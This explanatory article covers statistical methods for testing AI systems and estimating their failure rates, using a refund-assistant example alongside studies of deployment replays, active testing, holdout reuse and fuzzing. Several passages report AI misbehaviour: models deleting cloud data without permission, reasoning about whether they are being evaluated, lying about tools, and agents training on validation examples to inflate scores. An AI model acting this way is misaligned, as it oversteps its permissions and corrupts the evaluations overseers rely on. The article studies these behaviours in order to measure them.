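Some evidence suggests that replays can also estimate failure rates, though a convincing replay doesn't guarantee an accurate rate. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more severe actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. However, some of the replayed tasks came from use of an early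 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not based only on the older model's use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continued the same 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged severe actions in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but with so few flagged cases, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

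### Do the models notice?

Because Deployment Simulation uses real messages, it should avoid many of the cues that let a model recognize a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified transcripts as real use or a test, and monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being tested or about how it would be graded or overseen.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Other tests |
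|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasons about being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The other tests included programming benchmarks, mathematics problems and alignment tests. The classifier often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to create a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

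These results are for chat with one model. In the coding simulation with GPT-6 Astra, 9.6% of the continuations contained reasoning about being evaluated, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. The original tasks came from several models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase is due to the simulation and how much to Astra being more suspicious in general. When OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model had voiced a suspicion of being evaluated, Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This check would miss any suspicion that Astra didn't put into words.

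### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

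The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better on a category, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge increased the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

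Some errors were much larger than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors for six behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as those for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An old collection of short chats is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave.

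WildChat does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 of its prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The agreement is surprising because Petri tests for dangerous behaviour in invented scenarios, while most WildChat prompts are harmless. Ordinary failures may predict dangerous ones, or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary failures such as overconfidence. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

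### Failures too rare to sample

If a model causes a disaster in one of ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including any such case, and the audit would still have to recognise it. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten of these disasters daily. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

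The refund shop would reach this limit much sooner. If it replays 20,000 conversations, it should find about 40 false promises at the current rate, enough for a rough forecast. But a failure that happens once a week, or once in 100,000 conversations, has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate afterwards. That could help with rare failures in familiar situations, but not with situations that never came up with the old model. If the new assistant can also change delivery addresses, last month's conversations won't show whether it would send Priya's coat to a stranger who knows her order number.

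## Does a test suite that keeps adapting still give an accurate failure rate?

An adaptive generator searches for failures, so the refund assistant fails more often in its tests than in real conversations. Suppose 5% of the assistant's real conversations concern partial returns, in which a customer sends back only some of the items in an order. The assistant fails in 2.1% of these and in 0.1% of all others. Its overall failure rate is 0.05 · 2.1% + 0.95 · 0.1% = 0.2%.

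Tests on partial returns soon prove more likely to fail, so the generator uses 800 of its 1,000 tests on them. About 17 tests should fail, nearly all of them on partial returns, so the raw failure rate is 1.7%, more than eight times the true rate. Statisticians call this selection bias. Running more tests doesn't remove it, since 100,000 tests with the same split would also give 1.7%.

### Correcting for the choice of tests

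Assume for now that the generator draws its tests at random from real conversations on each topic. The shop can then calculate a failure rate for each topic and weight it by the topic's share of traffic:

0.05 · (16.8 / 800) + 0.95 · (0.2 / 200) = 0.2%.

This is correct on average, but any single estimate may be far off. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

√(Σ w² · p(1 − p) / n),

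where w is a topic's share of traffic, p its failure rate and n its number of tests. With the 800 tests on partial returns, this gives 0.21 percentage points. A plain random sample of 1,000 conversations has a standard error of 0.14.

The adaptive sample does worse because only 200 tests represent 95% of the traffic. In about 82% of runs, those 200 tests contain no failure and the estimate is about 0.1%, half the true rate. If they contain one failure, the estimate is about 0.6%. The runs without a failure are especially misleading because the shop would put an observed rate of zero into the formula and get a standard error of only 0.03 percentage points.

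By the statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule, the estimate is most precise when each topic's number of tests is proportional to w · √(p(1 − p)). For the shop, the rule gives about 193 tests on partial returns.

| Tests on partial returns | Other tests | Expected failures found | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 17 | 0.21 |
| 525 | 475 | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| 193 | 807 | 5 | 0.12 |
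| About 50 (random sample) | About 950 | 2 | 0.14 |

The best allocation for finding failures thus differs from the best one for measuring the failure rate. To find as many failures as possible, the shop would run all 1,000 tests on partial returns and learn nothing about the other 95% of its traffic. If it instead runs 525 tests on partial returns and the rest on other traffic, it finds nearly six times as many failures as with random sampling and measures the overall rate equally well.

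The general method is importance weighting. With P(x) and G(x) again as input x's shares of real conversations and of generated tests, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ [P(x) / G(x)] · fail(x),

where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. In the run with 800 tests on partial returns, a failure on that topic has a weight of 5/80, or 0.0625, and any other failure has a weight of 95/20, or 4.75. One failure elsewhere therefore counts as much as 76 failures on partial returns.

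The shop can use this method only if it knows both shares, which is unlikely if a language model writes the tests. Suppose the generator writes the hardest questions it can about partial returns, and the assistant fails on 30% of them. Weighting by topic then gives an overall failure rate of 1.6%, which is unreliable because these questions don't represent what customers ask about partial returns. Weighting also can't correct for inputs that the generator never picks.

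### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, designed a method for cases where inputs are plentiful and correct answers are expensive. The tester has a pool of N inputs and can afford to label M of them. A second model, the surrogate, helps choose which ones:

1. The surrogate predicts how wrong the tested model is likely to be on each unlabelled input.
2. The tester draws one input at random, with a probability proportional to the predicted error. Every input keeps at least a small chance.
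3. A person labels the input, and the tester may retrain the surrogate with the new label.
4. After M rounds, the tester averages the errors, multiplying the error from round m by

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the tester drew that input. If every remaining input was equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An input that the surrogate considered easy has a smaller q and a larger weight. The estimate is correct on average even if the surrogate is poor, but a poor surrogate makes it noisier.

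In tests on image classifiers, active testing matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter as many labels on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on a harder one with 100 categories. Kossen and colleagues advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate, because this can't reveal mistakes the model makes with confidence.

The surrogate has to identify individual mistakes. If the shop's surrogate predicts only that partial returns fail 21 times as often as other conversations, drawing tests in proportion to predicted error produces the 525 tests in the table, which give an estimate no more precise than one from a random sample.

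*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes a variant that uses the surrogate's predictions for the whole pool as the estimate, which requires a better surrogate. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), Berrada, Kossen and colleagues found this variant less reliable with the low-compute surrogates they wanted to use, so they kept the weighted average. As a surrogate, they used a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retrained it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could be used to test a model with 70 billion. On text classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, the estimate's error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling.

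The method failed for one combination of surrogate, model and dataset because many labels were wrong. Of the 136 examples with the largest apparent errors, 67% were mislabeled, and the problem disappeared when Berrada and colleagues removed all 136. Wrong labels are especially harmful here because they create large apparent errors on inputs where the surrogate predicts none, and those inputs have the largest weights.

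Both studies compared methods by median squared error, which hides occasional very bad estimates. The shop's run with 800 tests on partial returns would look about as accurate as a random sample by that measure, although its mean squared error is more than twice that of the random sample.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the mean squared error and tested models that write out their answers. The weighted average was no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. If the surrogate has high confidence in an answer that the tested model gets wrong, that single failure can receive an enormous weight.

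The revised method weights groups of questions instead of individual questions. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the tester sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. The tester then draws questions at random within each group and weights the groups by size. Neyman's rule sets the number of tests per group, using the surrogate's consistency in place of the unknown failure rate. This saved 15% to 28% of the labels on the four benchmarks, an average of 23%. On one benchmark, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 labels from simple random sampling.

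The method adds 0.75 to each group's estimated spread, which can't exceed 0.5, so no group can receive more than about 1.7 times as many tests per question as another. This limits both the harm from a bad surrogate and the possible gain. The benchmarks had short answers that a program could check, so a team testing long conversations may not save as much.

### Choosing a sample that resembles real use

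A tester can also choose a small sample that resembles the whole pool, so that the estimate needs no weights. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, measured resemblance by the outputs of the neurons in a network's last hidden layer. They divided each neuron's output range into 20 sections and recorded how often the pool of unlabelled inputs from real use fell into each. They started with a sample of 30 random inputs, then repeatedly drew 300 random groups of five and added the group that brought the sample's distribution closest to the pool's.

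This method is designed to reach each section as often as real use does, whereas neuron coverage rewards reaching every section. Across 20 experiments with image and driving networks, the method needed roughly half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler method that groups inputs by the network's confidence. The 80% of inputs with the highest confidence received only 20% of the tests. With well-trained digit classifiers, this cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by 62% to 80%. But with classifiers trained on mislabelled digits, the variance was about three to four times that of random sampling, because these classifiers made many confident mistakes, which too few tests covered. The shop has the same problem with its 200 tests for 95% of its traffic. It can't know in advance whether its assistant's confidence is reliable,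 since that is part of what it wants to test.

### Repairing a system until it passes

Weighting can't correct an estimate if developers have changed the assistant to pass the tests. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts on the same 400 hard questions. Each prompt has a true failure rate of 10% on such questions, so their scores differ only by luck. If their mistakes are independent, the best prompt will seem to fail on only about 7%. The shop will choose it, report 7% and still see 10% in use. In practice, similar prompts fail on many of the same questions, so the gap will be smaller, but it can grow again if the shop then tests 20 variations of the winner on the same questions.

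Hiding the questions helps, but every score still reveals something about them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout, a hidden set that answers many questions while revealing very little. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, does the following for each new version of the assistant:

1. It computes the failure rate on the visible tests and on the hidden set.
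2. If the two rates differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the visible rate. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden rate with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual in the data. Here it prevents developers from fitting their repairs to individual hidden conversations. The visible rate must be a fair estimate, but the raw rate from an adaptive suite would often be far from the hidden rate and would quickly use up the budget. The shop would therefore have to supply a reweighted rate.

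The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer about m versions is within τ of the true rate, as long as fewer than B versions have overfitted. The required size of the hidden set grows in proportion to

[ln(m/β) / τ²] · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of versions that overfit matters much more than the total number of versions, which appears only inside logarithms. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the number of overfit versions as the method's main limit, because a hidden set ten times as large can handle only about a hundred times as many of them.

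The constants in the proof are also too large for the refund shop. For 100 versions, a budget of ten and answers within five percentage points at 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 55 million hidden conversations, or more than ten years of traffic. If the shop had fixed all 100 versions in advance, a standard bound would require about 1,660 conversations. It could instead draw a fresh sample of 1,660 for each version, or 166,000 in total. Thresholdout may work with far fewer conversations than its proof requires, but the guarantee would no longer apply. With 100,000 new conversations a week, the shop would do better to use fresh samples.

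### Have reused tests become misleading in practice?

Machine learning researchers have used the same public test sets for years, and overfitting has been smaller than theory led people to fear. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on one new set and 11% to 14% lower on the other, but the ranking of the models stayed the same, according to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). Differences between the old and new images seem to explain most of the drop. Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred machine learning competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

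Fregonara and colleagues then deliberately overfitted to the test set. They trained 36,000 image and language models, with 12 to 142 million parameters in the language models, and chose training settings by their score on either a separate validation set or the test set. Using the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on an image benchmark and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task. The increase was smaller than the usual variation between runs in 35 of 40 cases, and the best model stayed the same on every benchmark.

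This reassures someone choosing the best model, but the refund shop wants to know how often its assistant fails. Averaging more runs doesn't remove the inflation, because the error is always in the same direction. Fregonara and colleagues also tried only 30 random settings per run, whereas an adaptive developer would use earlier scores to choose the next setting.

Evidence from recent language models suggests that the risk depends on what developers can see. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks. When the agents saw only an overall score for each attempt, the models' performance on the reused validation data closely matched their performance on data the agents never saw, even after up to several hundred attempts. The agents did about as well when they learned only whether an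 attempt had beaten the previous best.

Bertran and colleagues then gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. To detect this, the researchers gave a fresh agent a description of the winning strategy, at most 128 tokens long, and no access to the validation data. The fresh agent failed to reproduce the result at every one of these 38 checkpoints and at only six of the other 64.

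The agents' instructions were deliberately extreme, but the shop's developers are in a similar position because they read the failing conversations before they write a repair. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a small, old model built to cheat on public test questions scored higher than the leading models of the time on nine of ten tasks.

Detailed scores can also mislead, even if the questions stay secret. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) simulates an attack on four language model benchmarks. The attacker creates thousands of "routers", each assigning every question at random to one of two models. Some routers score well by luck, and the attacker combines these into a final router that follows their majority vote. When the benchmark announced only new records in the overall score, the final router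 came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the benchmark released separate scores per task for routers that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task.

Allouah and Duchi also proved that the test set may have to be much larger when submissions are judged on many separate criteria. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when there is a single score, but with enough criteria it grows with the square root of that number in the worst case. They leave open how often ordinary development causes such problems. An adaptive suite that reports a failure rate for every topic gives feedback on many criteria, so the good record of single-score benchmarks may not apply to it.

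### Checking until the result looks good

Even if the shop samples conversations at random and leaves the assistant unchanged, it can get a false result by choosing when to stop testing. Dwork and colleagues count checking a stopping condition as one way of reusing a holdout set. If the shop wants to show that fewer than 0.2% of conversations fail, the usual 95% bound lets it stop after about 1,500 conversations with no failures, 2,400 with one or 3,150 with two. If the true rate is exactly 0.2%, each of these checks alone has a 5% chance of a false pass. But if the shop keeps testing after each unsuccessful check, it has about a 14% chance of a false pass within 5,900 conversations, and it will eventually pass if it never stops trying.

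An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size, fixed in advance. An always-valid interval Cₙ satisfies the stronger condition

P(p is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 95%,

so the shop can recalculate it after every conversation and stop whenever it likes.

The shop can construct such an interval by treating testing as a bet. It starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is 0.2% or higher. Every correct conversation multiplies its money by 0.9995/0.998, or about 1.0015, and every failure multiplies it by 0.25. If the true rate is 0.2%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the rate is higher, the shop loses money on average. In either case, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, so the shop can stop and reject the claim as soon as it has $20. To get a full interval, it makes a similar bet against every possible failure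 rate and keeps the rates for which the bet hasn't yet reached $20.

With this freedom, the shop needs about 2,000 conversations without a failure instead of 1,500, and each failure adds about 920. The bet is also valid only if the failure rate stays the same, so the shop has to start again with $1 after every change to the assistant.

Bertran and colleagues calculated intervals that remain valid even as the agent changes its model between checks. The intervals hold because the agent learns only whether each attempt is an improvement, which limits the number of possible histories. With 5,000 examples, 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, their basic formula gives a margin of 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A tighter version can cut these margins by up to about half when accuracy is high, but the margins are still too wide to measure a failure rate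 of 0.2%.

### Keeping a separate random sample

The simplest solution is to keep a random sample of real conversations that the generator never sees. The shop could randomly draw 3,000 of last week's conversations, have the current version of the assistant answer them, and use them only to estimate the failure rate. It should find about six failures, which gives an estimated rate of about 0.2% with a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. It can include extra conversations about partial returns if it records each conversation's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It still has to correct the estimate for the judge model's mistakes.

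Developers also shouldn't see the sample until the shop has recorded the failure rate. They can then use its failures to write repairs and regression tests, but the shop needs a new sample to measure the repaired assistant. If AI agents write the repairs, telling them not to look at the sample isn't enough. Bertran and colleagues stored the hidden data outside the agents' workspace and used the final holdout only after the agents had finished.

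The shop should report the random sample's failure rate separately from the adaptive suite's results. If repairs reduce the suite's failure rate from 20% to 2% but the random sample's rate stays at about 0.2%, the repairs may have fixed problems too rare to affect the overall rate, or the assistant may have improved only at passing the suite.

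## Where adaptive and simpler testing have been compared, which did better?

An adaptive generator does extra work for each test, such as measuring coverage, retraining a model of the system or prompting a language model for better questions. A tester could spend that time or money on more random tests, so a comparison that gives both methods the same number of tests favours the adaptive one.

### When guidance is worth its cost

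Suppose a fault affects 1% of inputs. Random testing needs 100 tests on average to hit it, and a guided generator needs five. Guidance then pays only while each guided test costs less than 20 random ones. In general, the guided generator wins if

c < n_random / n_guided,

where c is the cost of a guided test divided by the cost of a random one. Many reported gains leave less room than this. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, combined coverage criteria produced 29% more failures from the same number of texts, so the advantage disappears if measuring coverage makes each text 29% more expensive.

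The value of c depends largely on the cost of the oracle. At the refund shop, an employee's three-minute check costs $1 and running a question costs one cent, so an unguided test costs $1.01. If the generator spends another 20 cents choosing the question, a guided test costs $1.21 and c is about 1.2. If a program could judge the answers for free, the costs would fall to 1 cent and 21 cents, c would be 21, and the guided generator in the example would do worse than the unguided one.

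Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), worked out the limit for a related goal, which is to check a given share of a program's inputs as quickly as possible. They divide the inputs into k regions in which the program either always fails or never does, so one test is enough to check a whole region. They then compare random testing with an ideal guided method that never tests the same region twice:

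1. To check a share x of the inputs, the guided method needs k · x tests on average, which take as long as c · k · x random tests.
2. After n random tests, a region that holds a share p of the inputs is still unchecked with a probability of about e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution to the unchecked share, p · e^(−np), can't exceed 1/(e · n).
3. All k regions together therefore leave at most k/(e · n) of the inputs unchecked on average, so random testing needs no more than about k/(e · (1 − x)) tests.
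4. The guided method is slower than this if c exceeds 1/(e · x · (1 − x)).

| Share of inputs to check | Highest cost of a guided test, in random tests |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 4.1 |
| 99% | 37 |
| 99.9% | 368 |

If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a guided test must take less than 41 milliseconds for guided testing to check 90% of the inputs faster. This limit is higher when more of the inputs must be checked, because more and more random tests fall in regions that have already been checked.

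These limits overstate how much guided tests can cost and still break even. If all regions are the same size, the break-even cost for 90% is only about 2.6 times that of a random test. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) ran 24,000 simulations and found that guided tests had to be significantly cheaper than the limit suggests. Guided tests could cost more when a few regions were huge and very many were tiny. They also tried a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to guided ones once those should discover more regions per unit of time. The hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better. The refund shop could likewise start with a random sample of conversations, which it needs anyway to estimate the failure rate, and then use a generator to look for rarer faults.

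The model fits an AI system only loosely. In the model, the same input always gives the same output, and the ideal method doesn't use failures to choose later tests, so it tests healthy regions as readily as faulty ones. If failures cluster, a generator that follows a failed question about sale items with one about gifts may find failures faster than the ideal method. Only experiments can show whether they cluster enough to make the guidance worthwhile.

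### What comparisons of fuzzers taught

Modern fuzzers generate tests for ordinary programs adaptively. AFL, the best known, randomly changes input files, keeps the files that reach new code and changes those further. This simple method can find more bugs than a more elaborate one. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) cites a 24-hour comparison in which AFL found 68 bugs and angr, a tool that reasons about the program's logic, found 16.

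Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every paper's evaluation. To see if the problems mattered, they used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL with AFLFast, a newer version designed to improve on it. The table shows how many crashing inputs each found in two programs, nm and gif2png.

| Comparison | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|
| nm, one run of each | about 1,200 | about 800 |
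| nm, median of 30 runs | 400 | about 1,250 |
| gif2png, after 13 hours | 0 | nearly 40 |
| gif2png, after 24 hours | 39 | 52 |
| nm, starting from a small set of files | 23 | 24 |

A single run of each fuzzer on nm could have made the worse one look better, and anyone who stopped testing gif2png after 13 hours would have concluded that AFL finds nothing in it. The choice of starting files mattered even more. AFLFast found over 1,000 crashes in nm when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a few real ones, which was no better than AFL.

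Counting crashes was also misleading, because AFL treats two crashes as different if they took different routes through the code, even when the same bug caused both. Klees and colleagues applied all later repairs to one program and checked which crashes each repair stopped. Nine repairs stopped 57,142 crashes that AFL had counted as different. AFLFast found many more of these crashes than AFL, but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run. The same problem affects the failure counts for AdaTest and other AI testing tools.

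Google built FuzzBench, a free service, to make better comparisons of fuzzers easier. In *FuzzBench*, Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues (2021) describe its standard experiment, which runs each fuzzer 20 times for 23 hours on each of 22 real programs and applies statistical tests. They estimate that a sound comparison of ten fuzzers on 20 programs takes about 11 years of processor time and costs over $2,000. FuzzBench ranks fuzzers mainly by code coverage, because real bugs are sparse and a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never reaches. That reasoning doesn't apply to the refund assistant, which runs nearly the same code for every message.

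*My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) describes 616 further experiments that varied the number of runs, their length, the starting files and the programs. To avoid counting false positives, the researchers ran each crashing input on both the faulty and the repaired version of the program. The shop could likewise count a question as detecting the gift fault only if the assistant fails on it before the repair but not after.

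Many researchers still compared fuzzers without adequate statistics. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 63% used no statistical test, and 55% included at least one experiment run fewer than ten times. Some researchers used a test but had too few runs for it to reach significance. With three runs of each of two fuzzers, there are 20 ways to divide the six results between them, and in two of these one fuzzer wins every comparison. Equally good fuzzers would therefore produce such a result 10% of the time, so the usual rank test can't reach the 5% level.

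Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce eight papers and could not fully confirm their claims. The team picked papers whose evaluations had caught its attention, so they weren't a random sample. One was about MemLock, a fuzzer guided by how much memory a program uses. On three programs, MemLock produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL but found three bugs, while AFL found four.

### A guided search for disagreements

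In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that searches for images on which two classifiers disagree. A generative model generates each image from a list of numbers, and an evolutionary search changes the numbers. The search favors images that make the classifiers disagree strongly and images that differ from those already found.

DiffGAN and DRfuzz, an earlier adaptive tool, ran for the same amount of time, so the comparison accounted for the computing time that guidance takes. On average, DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements between classifiers. There were only three runs per setting, but DiffGAN found more disagreements in every run on all eight pairs of classifiers. People also judged a larger share of its images valid, for example 91% compared with 82% for one pair.

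A smaller experiment comes closer to separating guided from unguided testing. Aghababaeyan and colleagues switched off one reward at a time, with these results for one pair of classifiers:

| What the search rewards | Images on which the classifiers disagree | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement and variety | 80,700 | 2,397 |
| Disagreement only | 109,146 | 739 |
| Variety only | 14,538 | 2,656 |

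The search for variety alone ignores the classifiers' answers. Adding the reward for disagreement produced more than five times as many disagreements and reduced variety only slightly. The ratio was almost the same with a second pair of classifiers. This is good evidence that feedback from earlier results helps a search. But nobody grouped the 80,700 images by cause, and the nine repairs that accounted for 57,142 crashes suggest there may be far fewer faults than images.

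### Choosing which answers to check

When a tester already has plenty of inputs, the problem is to choose which outputs a person should check. DeepGini is a simple score for this purpose. If a classifier gives class i the probability pᵢ, the score is

1 − Σ pᵢ².

This is the chance that two answers drawn at random from those probabilities would differ. Suppose the shop uses a classifier to decide what to do with each request:

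| Request | Refund | Exchange | Refuse | DeepGini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes bought ten days ago | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.185 |
| Gift from a sale | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1 − (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625) = 0.655 |

DeepGini is an uncertainty score that uses only the probabilities the classifier already produces. An employee with time to check only one decision would check the one DeepGini rates most uncertain. *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* compares DeepGini and softmax entropy, another uncertainty score, with neuron coverage and two measures of surprise.

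In a 2022 replication study, Weiss and Tonella found that simple uncertainty scores were competitive with more elaborate methods. This result counts against the elaborate methods all the more because they use more resources, and would have to find clearly more failures to justify that.

The refund assistant writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list, but the shop can estimate the probabilities by asking each question several times. In 20 runs of Priya's question about her sister's gift, the assistant made a false promise 16 times and refused four times, which gives a score of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. Like a monitor based on uncertainty, the score misses consistent mistakes. If the assistant had made the false promise every time, the score would be zero and the employee would check that question last.

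### Testing a model alone or inside its system

A simpler test can also mislead because it leaves out the rest of the system. *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* (Ul Haq, 2022) compared two ways of testing networks that steer a car. In offline testing, the network receives a fixed series of images and the tester compares its steering angles with the correct ones. In online testing, the network drives a car in a simulator, so each decision affects what it sees next. The two methods gave inconsistent results in some scenarios.

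Small errors can add up in online testing. If a car travels at 20 metres per second and points one degree away from the lane's direction, it drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres a second. After four seconds it is 1.4 metres off course, but an offline test would show only a series of small errors. A brief large error, however, may do no harm if the network corrects it in the next few images.

Online tests take a long time because realistic simulators are slow. Ul Haq examined whether offline results could reduce the number of simulations needed, and built a tool called SAMOTA that uses faster models to imitate the simulator during the search. Ul Haq's tools performed better than the alternatives in statistical tests. Using a faster imitation lowers c, so guidance is more likely to be worthwhile.

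At the refund shop, an offline test would give the assistant a question and the correct order record. An online test would make it look up the order itself and continue the conversation. If the order system doesn't show that a coat was on sale, the assistant could pass every offline test and still make false promises to customers in use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation suggests that such differences matter, since an imperfect replay environment caused most of its largest forecasting errors.

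### Seeded faults and real ones

Researchers often insert, or seed, faults themselves so that they know the total and can measure what share a method finds. In 2018, Klees and colleagues recommended measuring fuzzers against known bugs, and included LAVA, a set of programs with seeded bugs, as one way to do so. By 2024, Schloegel and colleagues considered one version, LAVA-M, flawed because its bugs were easy for fuzzers to find and unlike real ones. Of the 150 papers they reviewed, 26 had used LAVA-M.

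*FIXREVERTER* describes a more realistic way to insert bugs, based on repairs of real security flaws. The tool looks for code that resembles one of these repairs, such as a check that stops an operation under certain conditions, and undoes it. It inserted nearly 8,000 bugs into ten programs. Five fuzzers together found 219 of them, and 19% of those were each found by only one fuzzer. Fuzzers may therefore complement each other, so a team that switches to the one with the highest total could miss some bugs that its previous fuzzer would have found.

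Seeded faults can still be useful. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, cite a 2005 study by Andrews, Briand and Labiche to support using them to simulate programmers' mistakes. But the refund assistant's trouble with gifts isn't a programmer's mistake, and seeded faults may be much easier to find. If an engineer changes the return limit in the prompt to 300 days, the assistant will get most questions about late returns wrong, and any generator will find the fault within a few tests. The gift fault causes 40 failures in 100,000 conversations, so random testing would need 2,500 conversations on average to hit it once. A comparison that uses only easy faults can make random testing look as good as an adaptive generator, because guidance adds little when any generator finds the faults quickly. The shop could get a more realistic fault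 by undoing the fix for Priya's problem.

### The 85.71% claim for a combined framework

*Testing Modern AI Systems* (Patel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's community site, presents a framework that combines many of these methods, including adversarial, metamorphic and differential testing, formal verification and monitoring in use. The summary reports a fault detection rate of 85.71% from "extensive experimental validation", but Patel doesn't give the number of faults or name a method that the framework was compared with.

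The 85.71% detection rate almost certainly comes from Rehman and Izurieta, whose work on metamorphic testing Patel cites elsewhere in the post. Patel later attributes the figure to DiffGAN, but in the DiffGAN paper, 85.71% is the accuracy of one of the classifiers. Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted disagreements between classifiers in that paper, not detected faults.

Rehman and Izurieta tested two networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They inserted 103 defects into the code and discarded those that were invalid, crashed the program or made no difference to its behaviour, which left seven per network. For each of seven metamorphic relations, they trained a network 30 times on the original data and 30 times on altered data, and used statistical tests to see if the results broke the relation. They detected six of the seven defects in each network.

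The figure represents 12 of 14 seeded defects. Even if those 14 were a random sample of all possible defects, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 57% to 98%. The published tables also cover only the defective versions, so they don't show how often a correct program would trigger a false alarm. If each of the seven relations had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms were independent, a correct program would break at least one relation about 30% of the time.

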